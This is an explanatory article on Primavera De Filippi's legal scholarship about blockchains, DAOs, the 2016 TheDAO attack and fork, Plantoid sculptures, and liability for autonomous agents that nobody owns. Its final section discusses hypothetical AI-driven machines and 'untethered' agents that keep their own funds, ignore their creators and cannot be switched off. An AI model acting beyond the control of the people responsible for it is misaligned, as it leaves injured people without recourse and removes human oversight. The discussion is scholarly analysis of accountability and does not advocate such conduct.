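# Primavera De Filippi on autonomous agents, DAOs and legal personhood

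## Who is Primavera De Filippi, and how can code act as law?

Primavera De Filippi is a legal scholar and artist who studies what happens to law when software enforces its own rules. Most of this work concerns blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin, and the programs that run on them. These programs can hold and pay out money, and may keep running when nobody can switch them off. Courts and regulators work by giving orders to somebody, usually an owner, a manager or a bank. De Filippi and various co-authors ask what law can do when there is nobody to give orders to.

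De Filippi earned a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence. They are now a director of research at the CNRS, the French national research agency, and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The European Research Council gave them €2 million to study how blockchains affect institutions and global governance, according to MyData's profile *Primavera De Filippi*. They co-founded COALA, a coalition on blockchain technology within the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, and the University of Geneva also lists them as a legal expert for Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. De Filippi is also an artist who uses blockchains and AI to make synthetic life forms, including a series called Plantoids.

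### A payment that nobody can stop

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep by following one protocol, so that no single operator can alter it. Each computer holds a copy, and if one changes its copy, the others detect the mismatch. Users can add entries but cannot edit or delete old ones. De Filippi writes mainly about blockchains that anyone may join without giving a name. Companies also run private blockchains, which pose a smaller legal puzzle because somebody decides who can join.

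Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also store and run programs. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and carries out its instructions when set conditions are met. Suppose Ana orders a table from Ben, a carpenter she knows only by a username. She loads the price into a smart contract that will pay Ben on 1 June. On 30 May the table arrives with a cracked leg. If she had arranged a bank transfer, she could call the bank, or ask a judge to order the bank to hold the money. But no bank controls the smart contract. Every computer on the network runs the same program, and no single computer can stop it for the others, so Ben will get the money on 1 June unless Ana included a way to cancel. She can still sue him for a refund if she can find out who he is.

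If two hundred people put money into one program, vote on which carpenters to hire, and have the program pay whoever wins the vote, they have roughly formed a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, Hassan and De Filippi (2021) define a DAO as a blockchain-based system through which people govern themselves by self-executing rules, without central control. They concede that the term is unsettled. Some people call a DAO decentralized because of the network it runs on, while others do so only if no small group dominates its decisions. "Autonomous" can mean that no human intervenes at all, or only that the organization does not depend on the whims of a few people. The first DAO to attract wide attention, a 2016 venture capital fund named TheDAO, raised $150 million from 11,000 investors.

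A carpenter cheated by a company can sue the company, because the law treats it as a person. If this DAO cheats a carpenter, it is less clear whom the carpenter can sue. Legal personhood is the legal capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Whether a DAO has it affects how far its members are protected from liability for its debts. COALA has drafted a model law that would grant legal personhood to some DAOs.

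### Merchants, the internet and lex cryptographia

In March 2015, De Filippi and Aaron Wright, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, gave the name "lex cryptographia" to the rules that smart contracts and DAOs administer, in *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia* (Wright and De Filippi, 2015). They predicted that as blockchains spread, government agencies and large companies could lose the ability to shape what scattered people do "through existing means". They were asking for new means of regulation rather than announcing its end.

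The Latin name alludes to two older bodies of rules, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Blockchains and the Emergence of a Lex Cryptographia* (2016) explains the comparison. Merchants in medieval Europe traded across many small principalities, but each ruler's authority stopped at the border. The merchants therefore developed their own customary rules, the lex mercatoria, which local legal systems later recognized, often because doing so brought rulers tax revenue. Something similar happened on the early internet, where users and companies relied on what the software allowed and on private arrangements such as licence agreements, which often ignored or displaced national rules. The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg called rules built into technology lex informatica. In both cases, the new infrastructure was at first almost the only constraint on what people could do. Customs and prices followed,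 and statutes tended to come last, often codifying what people already did.

The comparison is good evidence that order can develop without a state designing it. It is much weaker evidence that such an order stays beyond the state's reach, since both of the older examples ended up coexisting uneasily with national law. The comparison is also imperfect because merchants took their disputes to people who could consider an excuse, and Ana's smart contract has no step where a person can do that.

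Code already regulates people online, De Filippi told BREAKER in *The Authors of “Blockchain and the Law” Want You to Rethink the Internet* (2018), but a government can always pressure the company that manages the platform. Lex cryptographia differs because it has no such company, so the code "can no longer be influenced, at least not easily". Much of the later dispute is about how easily it can be influenced.

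### What law loses when it becomes code

The idea that software regulates people is older than blockchains. In 1999 the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that four forces shape what people do. Law forbids theft and punishes thieves. Social norms make it embarrassing to talk loudly in a meeting. Markets put a price on things. Architecture, meaning the natural and the built world, makes some acts easy and others impossible, such as when a city installs benches that nobody can lie down on. Online, the architecture is mostly software, which is why Lessig's slogan was "code is law".

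In *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, an essay first published in the journal First Monday in December 2016, De Filippi and Hassan (2018) amend this scheme by distinguishing natural constraints, such as a river, from those somebody chose, such as a bench. Software is a chosen constraint, and it is also very easy to write and copy. One person can write code that ends up constraining a very large number of strangers, whereas changing the law or a social norm takes more than one person.

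De Filippi and Samer Hassan, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, then divide the recent history of law and technology into four stages:

1. Publishers and governments put statutes and cases into databases.
2. Programmers built systems that help officials and firms reach decisions, for instance on taxes or credit scores.
3. Software began to enforce rules directly, whether or not a law stood behind them.
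4. People began to write the rules themselves as software, so that the code is the agreement and no separate legal text need exist.

The first three stages lead up to "code is law". The authors call the fourth, which they saw as only beginning, "law is code". They admit that smart contracts differ from earlier software more conceptually than technically, since a vending machine also enforces a small contract. On their account, people intend smart contracts to replace legal contracts, whereas earlier software only helped to carry them out. A blockchain then becomes a "regulatory technology", which people can use both to define rules and to enforce them.

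The part of this argument that has been tried in practice concerns digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that publishers put on songs, films and books. Copyright law acts *ex post*, since a court may punish someone after they make an illegal copy, while DRM acts *ex ante* by making the copy hard to produce. The locks rarely distinguish pirates from the libraries, teachers and parodists whom the law permits to copy, so lawful users lost freedoms that no legislature had taken from them. Some users wrote software to break the locks. After a 1996 treaty, many countries outlawed breaking them, so the code used to enforce copyright law itself needed legal protection.

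De Filippi and Hassan expect smart contracts to repeat this on a larger scale. Legal language is deliberately loose, so that judges can apply a rule to cases its drafters never imagined. A program's conditions must be specified in advance, so translating a rule into code almost always narrows it. They give the examples of a lock that opens only for the holder of a valid digital token, and so stays shut in a fire, and a car that negotiates its speed by smart contract and cannot make an exception for an injured passenger. Contract law also has safeguards that aren't written into individual contracts. A court may refuse to enforce a deal if one party signed under coercion or lacked the capacity to consent. A technically sound smart contract executes regardless, so it would have run the same way on 1 June even if Ben had threatened Ana into loading the money.

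Regulating through code also has a political drawback, because software makers can impose rules without the public debate that a legislature holds first. A programmer who turns an ambiguous statute into code has to pick one reading, and that reading becomes the rule for every user. De Filippi and Hassan also see code influencing law, with lawyers drafting increasingly precise clauses because machines handle them better.

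These arguments are based on the nature of code, with DRM as the main precedent, and in 2016 there were few smart contracts in use to check them against. Some of the losses also look avoidable. Ana could have named an arbitrator with the power to cancel the payment, but an arrangement that somebody can stop loses part of the independence that made it attractive. The same trade-off appears with facts. A blockchain cannot establish on its own that a table has a cracked leg, so a person or a sensor, which programmers call an oracle, has to report it. De Filippi and Hassan describe these contacts with the physical world as choke points, where courts regain some control.

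### Where governments can still act

In *Blockchain and the Law*, De Filippi and Wright (2018) expanded all this into a general thesis and changed the spelling to "lex cryptographica". They argue that cutting out middlemen is a blockchain's greatest asset and also the source of its legal trouble, because governments supervise banking and commerce largely through middlemen. They warn that if governments provide no protective mechanisms, the rule of law may give way to "algorithmic governance, operated exclusively through the rule of code" (quoted in Roberts's 2018 review for Fortune).

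The warning is conditional, and a late chapter of the book explains how governments can avoid the outcome. *Blockchain and the Law: A Critical Evaluation*, by four University of Amsterdam researchers (Quintais, Bodó and colleagues, 2019), sets out the chapter's list of pressure points, which De Filippi and Wright arrange by Lessig's four forces. Miners are the operators who add new entries to a blockchain in return for a reward, and exchanges are businesses where people trade cryptocurrency.

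| Lessig's force | Where a government can act | What it could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Law | End users; the networks that carry the data; internet service providers; cryptocurrency exchanges; miners; hardware makers; the code and its developers | Impose duties, bans or penalties |
| Markets | The price of a cryptocurrency | Buy or sell it, which makes the services it pays for dearer or cheaper |
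| Social norms | The community that develops and governs a blockchain | Influence how that community makes decisions |
| Architecture | The software itself | Require a back door, certify code, or write code of its own |

De Filippi told BREAKER that a government with power over the miners in its territory could have them ignore transactions from one application, ban particular smart contracts or favour others. Wright added in the same interview that mining on Bitcoin and Ethereum had become more concentrated, so miners were becoming an identifiable intermediary. This would help Ana only if enough miners were under the jurisdiction of a court she could reach, since a miner elsewhere could still process the payment.

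A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, quotes De Filippi and Wright as calling the approaches "incomplete solutions" and reports their conclusion that the best way to regulate a code-based system is through code. They also worry, as Quintais and colleagues note, that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation. Their moderate thesis is that regulation gets harder and has to aim at new targets, and that it works better where power over the network has concentrated.

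### Order without law, a second time

Wright describes lex cryptographia as a way of creating "order without law", and the book also uses the phrase. Several reviewers found the idea familiar. In a *Book review* for the journal SCRIPTed, Savirimuthu (2019) suggests that anyone who remembers the file-sharing services of the 1990s and 2000s should be cautious about the promise. In *Code: And Other Laws of Blockchain*, Zou points out that the early internet raised the same questions about self-governing communities, and wanted more engagement with the scholarship of that time. Quintais and colleagues go furthest. They say the problem of governing a decentralized technology is at least as old as the printing press, and they think the book leaves readers believing that blockchains pose it for the first time.

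De Filippi and Wright had already conceded much of this in their book. Savirimuthu observes that they seem to doubt that lex cryptographica will come to dominate the world, and Zou finds passages where they acknowledge the parallels with the internet. They also suggest that blockchains could do to securities law what the internet did to copyright law. De Filippi told BREAKER that the whole concept of the book was that the internet's promise had not come true, and that blockchain was "kind of the same story", as governments, banks and large corporations took it up for their own ends.

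The objection is stronger on the use of evidence. File sharing had tested several of the levers in the table over many years, and De Filippi and Hassan had drawn on it two years earlier. Napster, which was run by a company, closed quickly under legal pressure, but its decentralized successor BitTorrent survived every attempt to shut it down. Lawmakers also put pressure on intermediaries, for example through the American takedown rules of 1998. Readers could have learned from that record which levers work against a system without a centre, and how much they harm bystanders. According to Quintais and colleagues, the chapter on regulation makes little use of it.

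The Amsterdam reviewers also find a tension in the book. Its early parts rest on the difficulty of regulating blockchains, but a later chapter explains in convincing detail how to regulate them. There is no contradiction if the thesis is only that regulation is difficult, but the ability to regulate blockchains weakens the book's claims about their benefits. For example, a censorship-proof publishing system is worth less if a government can order miners to ignore it.

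Another of their criticisms is that economic incentives appear only in a single footnote. These incentives provide much of a blockchain's permanence by making cheating ruinously expensive, though not impossible. In the example of the unstoppable payment, "nobody can stop it" therefore means something closer to "nobody can stop it at a price worth paying", and that price can change.

Zou and the Amsterdam group agree that the book sets code against law too starkly. Zou argues that blockchains were never outside the legal system, and that code always shapes people's behaviour alongside law, norms and markets. Quintais and his Amsterdam colleagues argue that the real conflict is between all private rule-making, whether by platforms or blockchains, and rules made by democratic institutions.

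De Filippi's later work moves some way towards these critics' position. In *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) treat blockchains as legal orders that coexist and compete with the state's. They open with the precedent of the internet, accepting that early claims of an ungovernable cyberspace were "overly ambitious" because control passed to a few large companies against which states could enforce the law. They also distinguish the rule *of* code, the phrase in the 2018 book's subtitle, from rule *by* code. Under rule by code, a platform company writes the software and is not bound by it, because it can rewrite it at will. Under the rule of code, everyone who uses the system is bound by a protocol that no one party controls. Changing the protocol requires the agreement of the people who run the network's computers, and those who refuse can keep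 using the old version, which splits the network in two.

Code only partly resembles the rule of law. Equal application is part of the rule of law, but De Filippi and Hassan had listed other parts that code tends to lack, such as public debate before a rule is adopted and a way to question it afterwards. Savirimuthu makes a similar point when he says the rule of law appeals because it can respond to tyranny, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm.

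De Filippi and colleagues derive two ways to regulate from this distinction. Governments can place legal duties and liabilities on whoever operates the network and have them build compliance into the software, as states did with internet companies. Or governments can use legal pressure to shift the norms of the community that governs a blockchain, and leave the community to change the protocol. De Filippi and colleagues call this second approach "regulation via governance" and think it suits the rule of code better. It relies more on what Lessig calls social norms than on what he calls architecture, and it presupposes that people still make decisions behind the self-executing program.

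## If code enforces the rules, who still has to be trusted?

In *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (2020), De Filippi, the legal scholar Morshed Mannan and the philosopher of technology Wessel Reijers argue that people who use a blockchain rely on confidence in how the system works, which in turn depends on trust in the people who run it. Supporters of Bitcoin often call blockchains "trustless" because strangers can trade on them without relying on a bank. De Filippi and her colleagues find the word misleading because it leaves open what people rely on instead.

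### Trust and confidence

The three take their distinction between trust and confidence from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who trust go ahead knowing that someone may let them down. A person who buys a used car could have bought a new one, so if the engine fails they will partly blame themselves for believing the dealer. People who have confidence do not think about the risk. They put a card into a cash machine and expect it to work as it did last week, and if it fails, they blame the bank rather than themselves.

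Trust also requires somebody who is free to betray it. If the buyer could predict everything the dealer would do, the buyer would not need to trust the dealer. Confidence requires only predictability, and people can have it without much understanding. Most passengers could not explain how a plane stays up, but they know that few planes crash and that engineers and regulators have checked theirs. Their confidence in the flight depends partly on trust in those experts. Confidence can also support trust. Patients find it easier to trust a doctor they have never met because they have confidence in the system that licenses doctors.

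Confidence in a blockchain comes partly from cryptography. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a payment from an account. Each batch of entries also contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous batch, which exposes any change to an old entry. Anyone who can read Bitcoin's code can also predict how fast the network will issue new coins. When De Filippi and colleagues wrote, the rate was 12.5 bitcoins about every ten minutes, and no central bank could issue more.

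The rest comes from economic incentives. Miners earn rewards for following the protocol, and if most of them conspired to cheat, the currency they earn could lose much of its value. Ben, the carpenter in the earlier example, can therefore be confident that the smart contract will pay him on 1 June, even if he does not trust Ana. Ana still has to trust Ben to build a sound table, because the network checks payments but not the quality of the furniture.

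De Filippi and colleagues write that mathematics does not require trust, to the extent that people can prove it works. This overstates the case for cryptography, most of which relies on the unproven assumption that certain problems are very hard to solve. In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, so it does not show whether any particular blockchain is affected.

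### The people behind the protocol

The 2020 article names four groups whom users still have to trust. The first is large businesses, such as exchanges and mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. In September 2019, the three largest Bitcoin pools controlled nearly half of that network's computing power, and two pools controlled a similar share of Ethereum's. A group with more than half can override everyone else. An attacker would need this power, but pools have also used it to repair Bitcoin. In 2013, an incompatibility between two versions of Bitcoin's software split the record in two. The largest pools agreed to return to the older version, and their combined power determined which record survived.

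Core developers also have to be trusted, because anyone may propose a change to the software but only a few people decide which changes to accept. De Filippi and colleagues borrow a comparison from the sociologist Adam Seligman, in which a client has confidence in a plumber's plumbing but would need trust to leave her child with him. Users may likewise have confidence in the developers' programming. But a change to the protocol can also move the price of a currency or favour some users over others, and the developers' skill does not ensure that they will make those decisions fairly.

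The remaining groups are holders and users of the currency, who can press for changes, and regulators, who can make it easier or harder for established institutions to adopt a network. Users can avoid some groups more easily than others. Ana can keep her currency without an exchange, but she cannot pay Ben without the operators who add entries to the blockchain. On Ethereum these operators are now validators, who put up currency as a deposit instead of spending computing power as miners did.

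*Trust in blockchain-based systems*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, defines trust more widely to include reliance on institutions and systems. By this definition, a blockchain moves trust from human intermediaries such as bankers to technological ones. The entry also places De Filippi and Hassan's 2016 essay among works that stress the "trustless" side of blockchains. If that reading is right, De Filippi's emphasis had changed by 2020.

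De Filippi and colleagues' 2020 article already contained a reason for the narrower definition, though they did not write a reply to the entry. They note that one can write a letter to a person or a company, but not to "the economy". A system has no intentions and cannot make a promise, so it cannot betray anyone. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers do not keep strictly to this usage in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), where they accept that people "trust" their government in a systemic sense.

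The disagreement is largely about words, since both sides think people remain involved. The narrower definition is still useful in practice, because when something goes wrong it helps distinguish a machine that malfunctioned from a person who could have acted differently.

### The attack on TheDAO

*Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018), which De Filippi co-wrote, reconstructs the events of 2016 at TheDAO, a venture capital fund that had raised $150 million. Investors were to choose projects, and a smart contract would pay out the money. Several people warned of security risks, and the fund's curators, prominent members of the Ethereum community, called for a halt to new funding proposals.

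Shortly after the fund went live, an anonymous attacker used a program to repeat a withdrawal before the contract updated its record of what the recipient was owed. This was possible because the contract sent out money first and updated the record afterward. The attacker moved 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a second DAO set up for the purpose. The ether was worth about $55 million and made up around 30% of the fund.

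The contract had run exactly as written. Its terms said that the code overrode any description of it, and an open letter of disputed authenticity, written in the attacker's name, claimed that the ether had been acquired legitimately. Investors correctly expected the code to run, but they also wrongly assumed that it would do what its programmers meant. They had little experience to base this assumption on, since the fund was less than three months old.

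TheDAO's rules allowed an upgrade to the contract but gave nobody a way to recover the ether. Some people in the Ethereum community wanted to do nothing, others wanted to freeze the funds, and a third group wanted a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own protocol that older software would not accept. The fork would move the ether to a new contract from which investors could withdraw it.

Opponents of the fork feared that a record changed once for political reasons could no longer count as permanent. Some also called it a bailout for core developers who had invested in the fund. Supporters replied that people should have the final say over code, that the theft was large enough to justify action, and that acting would keep regulators out.

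The community debated this on internet forums, in private talks with exchanges and large miners, and through votes by holders of ether or the fund's tokens. The core developers then released new software. Miners backed the fork by 89% to 11%, and the minority kept running the old protocol under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers write in New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men* that users had to trust the developers to write a fair and working remedy, and that miners had to trust each other to switch together. They also report that informal public polls had leaned against a fork. No group could have reversed the theft alone, but influence was very unequal. The developers wrote the remedy, and an ordinary user's opinion counted for much less than a large miner's computing power.

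### Who decides in an emergency?

Reijers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of governance. On-chain governance consists of rules and decision procedures written into the blockchain and enforced by the network. Off-chain governance is everything else that affects the network, such as developers' discussions, a community's customs and national law. The Tezos blockchain brings much of this on-chain by letting stakeholders approve changes to the protocol, including to the approval procedure. Ethereum had no on-chain procedure for undoing the theft, so its community had to decide off-chain.

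To explain why on-chain rules may run out, Reijers and colleagues draw on a dispute between two early twentieth-century legal theorists. Hans Kelsen held that a law is valid if another valid law authorizes it, and so on back to a basic norm that everyone presupposes. The system doesn't have to depend on anyone's personal will. Carl Schmitt replied that such a system is a machine that runs by itself and works only in normal times. In an emergency, or "state of exception", he argued, somebody has to decide that the ordinary rules no longer apply, and whoever decides is the real sovereign. Schmitt later embraced Nazism, and Reijers and colleagues say they use his criticism as a challenge without accepting it.

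On-chain governance resembles Kelsen's system, because the network accepts any payment that has the right form, whatever its purpose. The attack on TheDAO resembles Schmitt's emergency, because a series of formally valid transactions produced a result that most of the community rejected and no existing rule could deal with. A group of developers used a closed channel to work out how to get the major exchanges to halt trading, and the crisis ended with a new protocol. The paper also notes that many constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and for how long, whereas Ethereum had no such rules and no president or judge to apply them.

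The comparison is also weaker because the dissenting miners could keep the old protocol, whereas a government that declares an emergency binds even people who object. Keeping the old protocol did put the miners at a disadvantage, since most of the community had left for the other network.

Reijers and colleagues argue that the weakness is built into public blockchains and is not unique to one emergency. In their view, voting power on these blockchains depends on wealth or computing power, so a few private interests can combine when the rules give no answer.

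This can happen even when the rules do give an answer, as a later case shows. Steem, a blockchain that hosted a social network with over 1.5 million users, was run by elected "witnesses". Users voted for them, and each vote was weighted by how much currency the user had locked up. The founders had reserved a commanding share of that currency for themselves. In 2020, according to the New Public essay, one founder sold his tokens to the entrepreneur Justin Sun, who forced through a takeover despite users' protests. Users had trusted the largest holders not to use their votes this way, but no rule in the code prevented it.

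### Many centres of decision

De Filippi's grant from the European Research Council funded BlockchainGov, a project on how blockchains are governed and what makes their governance legitimate. Its researchers interviewed and observed blockchain communities, and tried out new forms of governance with some of them. *In Blockchain We Trust(Less)*, the project's official CORDIS report for January 2024 to June 2025, says that removing technical intermediaries does not always remove political ones. The researchers found practices and power relations that appear neither on the blockchain nor in formal documents. They also found that communities are increasingly writing their off-chain rules into constitutions. The report is a summary for the project's funder and gives little of the evidence behind its conclusions.

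The project borrowed polycentric governance from political theory. *Blockchain technology and polycentric governance* (De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system in which several independent decision-making centres with overlapping responsibilities compete and cooperate under shared rules. The report grew out of a year of discussions between academics and people who work on blockchains.

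The 2020 article illustrated the idea with New York City's water supply. The city, the state, a federal agency and local municipalities each had power over the land the water comes from. They negotiated an agreement, and an independent council monitors it and settles disputes.

De Filippi and colleagues found in 2020 that a few people dominate most blockchain networks once off-chain influence is included, even though the networks look polycentric if one counts the computers that run them. People gain influence on-chain through wealth and off-chain through technical skill and reputation. The researchers suggested safeguards from constitutional law, such as separating powers and limiting conflicts of interest, but left open how a network with no central authority could enforce them.

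Trust is hard to establish on a blockchain partly because people often do not know who the others are. In *Blockchain Technology, Trust & Confidence*, De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues (2022) explain that reputation works best in smaller groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that shared values are hard to check when people are known only by usernames. Technical security does not solve this problem, because it protects a network much better from outsiders than from its own miners and developers.

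The same report treats trust and confidence as sources of legitimacy, meaning that people accept someone's power over them as rightful. It draws on a study of policing in rural England, in which public support depended less on fear of crime than on whether people thought the police shared their values. By analogy, a technically reliable blockchain could still lose legitimacy if its community thought its developers were serving themselves.

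Users can leave a blockchain more easily than residents can leave a police district, which puts some pressure on those in charge. But leaving becomes harder once everyone else depends on the same network, and the report concludes that users then need a say in how it is run. Ethereum Classic's miners, for example, were free to stay on the original chain but could not keep most of the community with them.

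In *Blockchain governance*, a short book for general readers, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) bring these subjects together. They discuss the attack on TheDAO alongside the Steem takeover, and trace Bitcoin's origins to political movements that distrusted the state. They also connect emergencies and legitimacy with alegality, the quality of falling outside the law's existing categories.

### Governing the confidence machine

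In their 2025 article, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers place blockchains in a longer history of the web, in which each new technology moved the problem of trust somewhere else. The early web connected strangers who had little reason to trust each other, and fraud was common. Platforms such as Facebook and Airbnb then offered moderation and ratings, but users had to trust the companies, which often put profit first. De Filippi and her co-authors call these platforms "ruled by code" because the company can rewrite the rules, and contrast them with blockchain protocols, which are under the rule of code.

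English courts have considered whether people who own bitcoins are trusting the developers who maintain the software. Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, said that thieves had taken bitcoins worth £3 billion from his company, Tulip Trading. He argued that Bitcoin's core developers owed a duty to users and should write software to restore his access. The High Court rejected this because owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to "a fluctuating, and unidentified, body of developers". The Court of Appeal thought that such a duty might exist, since only the developers could fix the software.

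The article introduces a special issue of the journal Regulation & Governance, and most of the responses it proposes come from the other contributors. It sets them side by side without testing which works best:

- Balázs Bodó and De Filippi suggest smart contracts that someone can pause, independent checks of code, rewards for finding bugs, insurance and a way to resolve disputes. Where a service has an identifiable operator, they would regulate it like any other intermediary.
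- Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts recommend learning from company law, which tries to stop managers from exploiting shareholders, rather than from theories of the state.
- Darcy Allen, Chris Berg and Aaron Lane study the shared funds that blockchain projects hold. They favour combining methods such as elected committees, stakeholder votes and automatic payments.
- Shawn Bayern wants blockchain organizations to submit voluntarily to the law of organizations, because courts have long experience with events that nobody planned for.
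- Eric Alston proposes combining fixed rules with social norms, for example through an appeals process.

Several of these safeguards would give somebody discretion that the code was supposed to remove. A pause button might have limited the theft from TheDAO, but investors would have had to trust whoever held it. Allen, Berg and Lane describe the same problem at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange run through smart contracts. Several people must sign each payment from its treasury, which makes a hostile takeover harder but means users must trust a small group not to conspire. Bodó and De Filippi see a similar drawback in regulation, which can protect users from fraud but gives authorities a chance to interfere with the system. An appeals process needs arbitrators, and Alston considers it crucial how a community chooses and pays them.

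## Who answers for an autonomous agent that nobody owns?

An unowned agent is software that holds its own assets and keeps running without any person or company owning or controlling it. Since 2015, De Filippi has been building an artistic version called a Plantoid. It is a metal sculpture of a flowering plant, linked to a cryptocurrency wallet and a smart contract that pays people to build more Plantoids. In a 2017 interview with Artdependence, De Filippi called it their first attempt at a DAO in the physical world, made to address the legal issues that DAOs raise.

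### How a Plantoid reproduces

The cycle starts when a visitor who likes the sculpture sends it cryptocurrency. The sculpture moves in response, and its petals open further as its wallet fills. The money stays in the wallet until it reaches a threshold. The project gives $1,000 as an example, as quoted by the arts organization Furtherfield. The smart contract then opens a call for proposals, and artists and programmers describe the Plantoid they would make next.

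Software cannot judge the artistic merit of the proposals, so the donors choose. Each proposal has its own address on the blockchain, and donors vote by sending a tiny payment to the one they prefer. Votes count in proportion to donations, so someone who gave $500 of the $1,000 would have as much say as everyone else combined. The contract pays the money to the winner, who builds the new sculpture.

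According to David Weinberger's notes on a talk De Filippi gave at Harvard, a small share of the money goes to the earlier design. Artists therefore gain when other people copy and display their work, whereas under copyright they gain by keeping it scarce.

Later versions also produce digital art. In 2024, the auction house Sotheby's offered a *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*, with an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. The buyer would describe the future they dreamed of, and generative AI would turn the description into a video, delivered as an NFT, a unique blockchain token that records who holds a digital item. Donors to this version get a work they helped to create, without waiting for an artist to build a sculpture. A smart contract, rather than the AI, still governs the Plantoid's reproduction.

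De Filippi's *Arborithms* (2024) have no physical body. Each is a digital tree drawn from a genetic code in its NFT. Anyone can breed two trees by paying their holders a fee, which rises each time a tree reproduces to discourage people from always breeding the same trees.

### Does a Plantoid own itself?

*plantoid*, by De Filippi, Bovill and colleagues, calls the sculpture "self-owned" and says that nobody can buy, sell or own it as an object. It also acknowledges that the law does not treat the sculpture as a person and that the sculpture needs humans to survive and reproduce. Control over the sculpture and the money matters more than that need in deciding who answers for the sculpture, since a company cannot do anything without people either.

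The sculpture looks like ordinary property. De Filippi told Weinberger that they owned the physical Plantoid they had brought to the talk, but not its code or smart contract. If the object broke, they could build another and connect it to the same contract. The London gallery Gazelli Art House presents *Plantoid14*, made in 2023 from scrap metal and electronics, like any other work of art, with a copyright notice for the artist and a button for enquiries, though it gives no price and reports no sale.

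The claim is stronger for the money, though not in early Plantoids. These collected Bitcoin, and Furtherfield pointed out that Ethereum's smart contracts could not yet manage Bitcoin balances, so the contract could not have spent the donations by itself. If a Plantoid is funded in Ethereum's own currency and nobody keeps a key that can override the contract, only the code can spend the money. The code then controls the money without legally owning it, as a thief with a stolen key does. But that control is enough to make things difficult for anyone the agent harms.

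### Software that does not heed its creators

De Filippi raised that difficulty in *Ethereum: Freenet or Skynet?* (2014), a talk at Harvard more than a year before Ethereum launched. Freenet is a network designed to resist censorship, and Skynet is the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. De Filippi described DAOs that charge for their services and use the income to buy bandwidth and computing power. Once running, such a DAO would not need its creators or follow their instructions. De Filippi asked who would be accountable for it, and how it could pay damages if nobody could seize its assets.

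According to *etherum visits harvard* (2014), a listener's account from the blockchain company Eris Industries, many of the audience's questions were about enforcement. The listener thought De Filippi had explored both possibilities well but saw them as a false choice, because most technologies end up somewhere in between.

By 2018, De Filippi and Wright were applying the idea to machines. Their book, as quoted in the Cato Institute's review, anticipates "emancipated, AI-driven machines" that people could use for good or dangerous ends. They gave examples in a Slate article that year, which the blogger Jonathan Low reposted as *Blockchain May Make Internet of Things Devices More Productive* (2018). One was a small drone that a smart contract flew across a field in Russia in 2016, without a human pilot. They write that nobody could have changed its course without physically disabling the drone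 or modifying the blockchain. Those are large exceptions, since any machine within reach can be physically disabled.

Their main example is an imaginary robot that looks after elderly people, competes with human carers on price and quality, and keeps its earnings in digital currency. It spends them on electricity, repairs and upgrades, and no longer depends on its manufacturer. At the Harvard talk, De Filippi described a car that could similarly become independent by using its fares to buy itself from its first owner.

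### Who could pay for an injury?

Suppose the care robot gives Ana's father the wrong medicine, and his hospital treatment costs $40,000. The robot has $60,000 in a smart contract. American law on electronic contracts treats software as a passive tool of whoever controls it, much like a fax machine. That rule can bind a person to a purchase their device makes, but it offers little help here because nobody controls the robot.

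Ana's father might sue the developer. According to Weinberger's notes, De Filippi expected developers to bear more of the liability as users lost control, since an accident might result from a bug, poor security or a badly chosen rule. If the robot misread the label because of a defect, the father's claim looks plausible. But software without defects can also cause harm when it interacts with other devices in ways nobody predicted, and that harm is hard to trace to one developer.

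The person who put the robot into service is another possible defendant. A court might well find it careless to release a robot that nobody can switch off. But this person may be impossible to find or unable to pay. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson note that the person behind an agent may have died, may live in a country that ordinary legal claims cannot reach, or may have used a shell company with no money. They call an agent "untethered" when there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution.

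The case for holding the user responsible is weak here, because Ana's father, who hired the robot, is also its victim. Users who set up an agent themselves have more control, but Cowen and Pearson point out that thousands of people run open-source agents with nearly the same settings. The user whose agent causes harm may have been no more careless than the others.

The people who run the blockchain's computers did not choose the medicine either. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that these operators process transactions without judging their purpose, and would break the protocol if they refused some. But operators have more power than this suggests. De Filippi had argued that governments could order miners to ignore particular applications, and Ethereum's operators changed its protocol to reverse the theft from TheDAO. A change like that needs broad support, though, which a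 single hospital bill is unlikely to attract.

A judge can rule that the robot's $60,000 should pay for the treatment, but only the code can release the money. De Filippi and Wright say no one would have the authority to seize the assets unless the contract included a function for paying on a court's order. A court could still have the robot itself seized and sold, which might raise some money if the machine is valuable. De Filippi also suggested mandatory insurance for potentially harmful devices. Someone could build the premiums into the contract before releasing the robot, but a person who wanted to avoid responsibility would have little reason to.

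In 2022, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers analysed this gap between law and technical control as a form of alegality, drawing on the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. For Lindahl, a legal order sets boundaries on who may do what, when and where. An alegal act does not fit within those boundaries and calls them into question, whereas an ordinary crime breaks a rule without challenging them. Ethereum's co-founder Gavin Wood had used the word more broadly, for systems that resemble forces of nature and exist outside the law altogether. De Filippi and colleagues argue more narrowly that people can design technology to make alegal acts possible, but that law can still influence the people around it.

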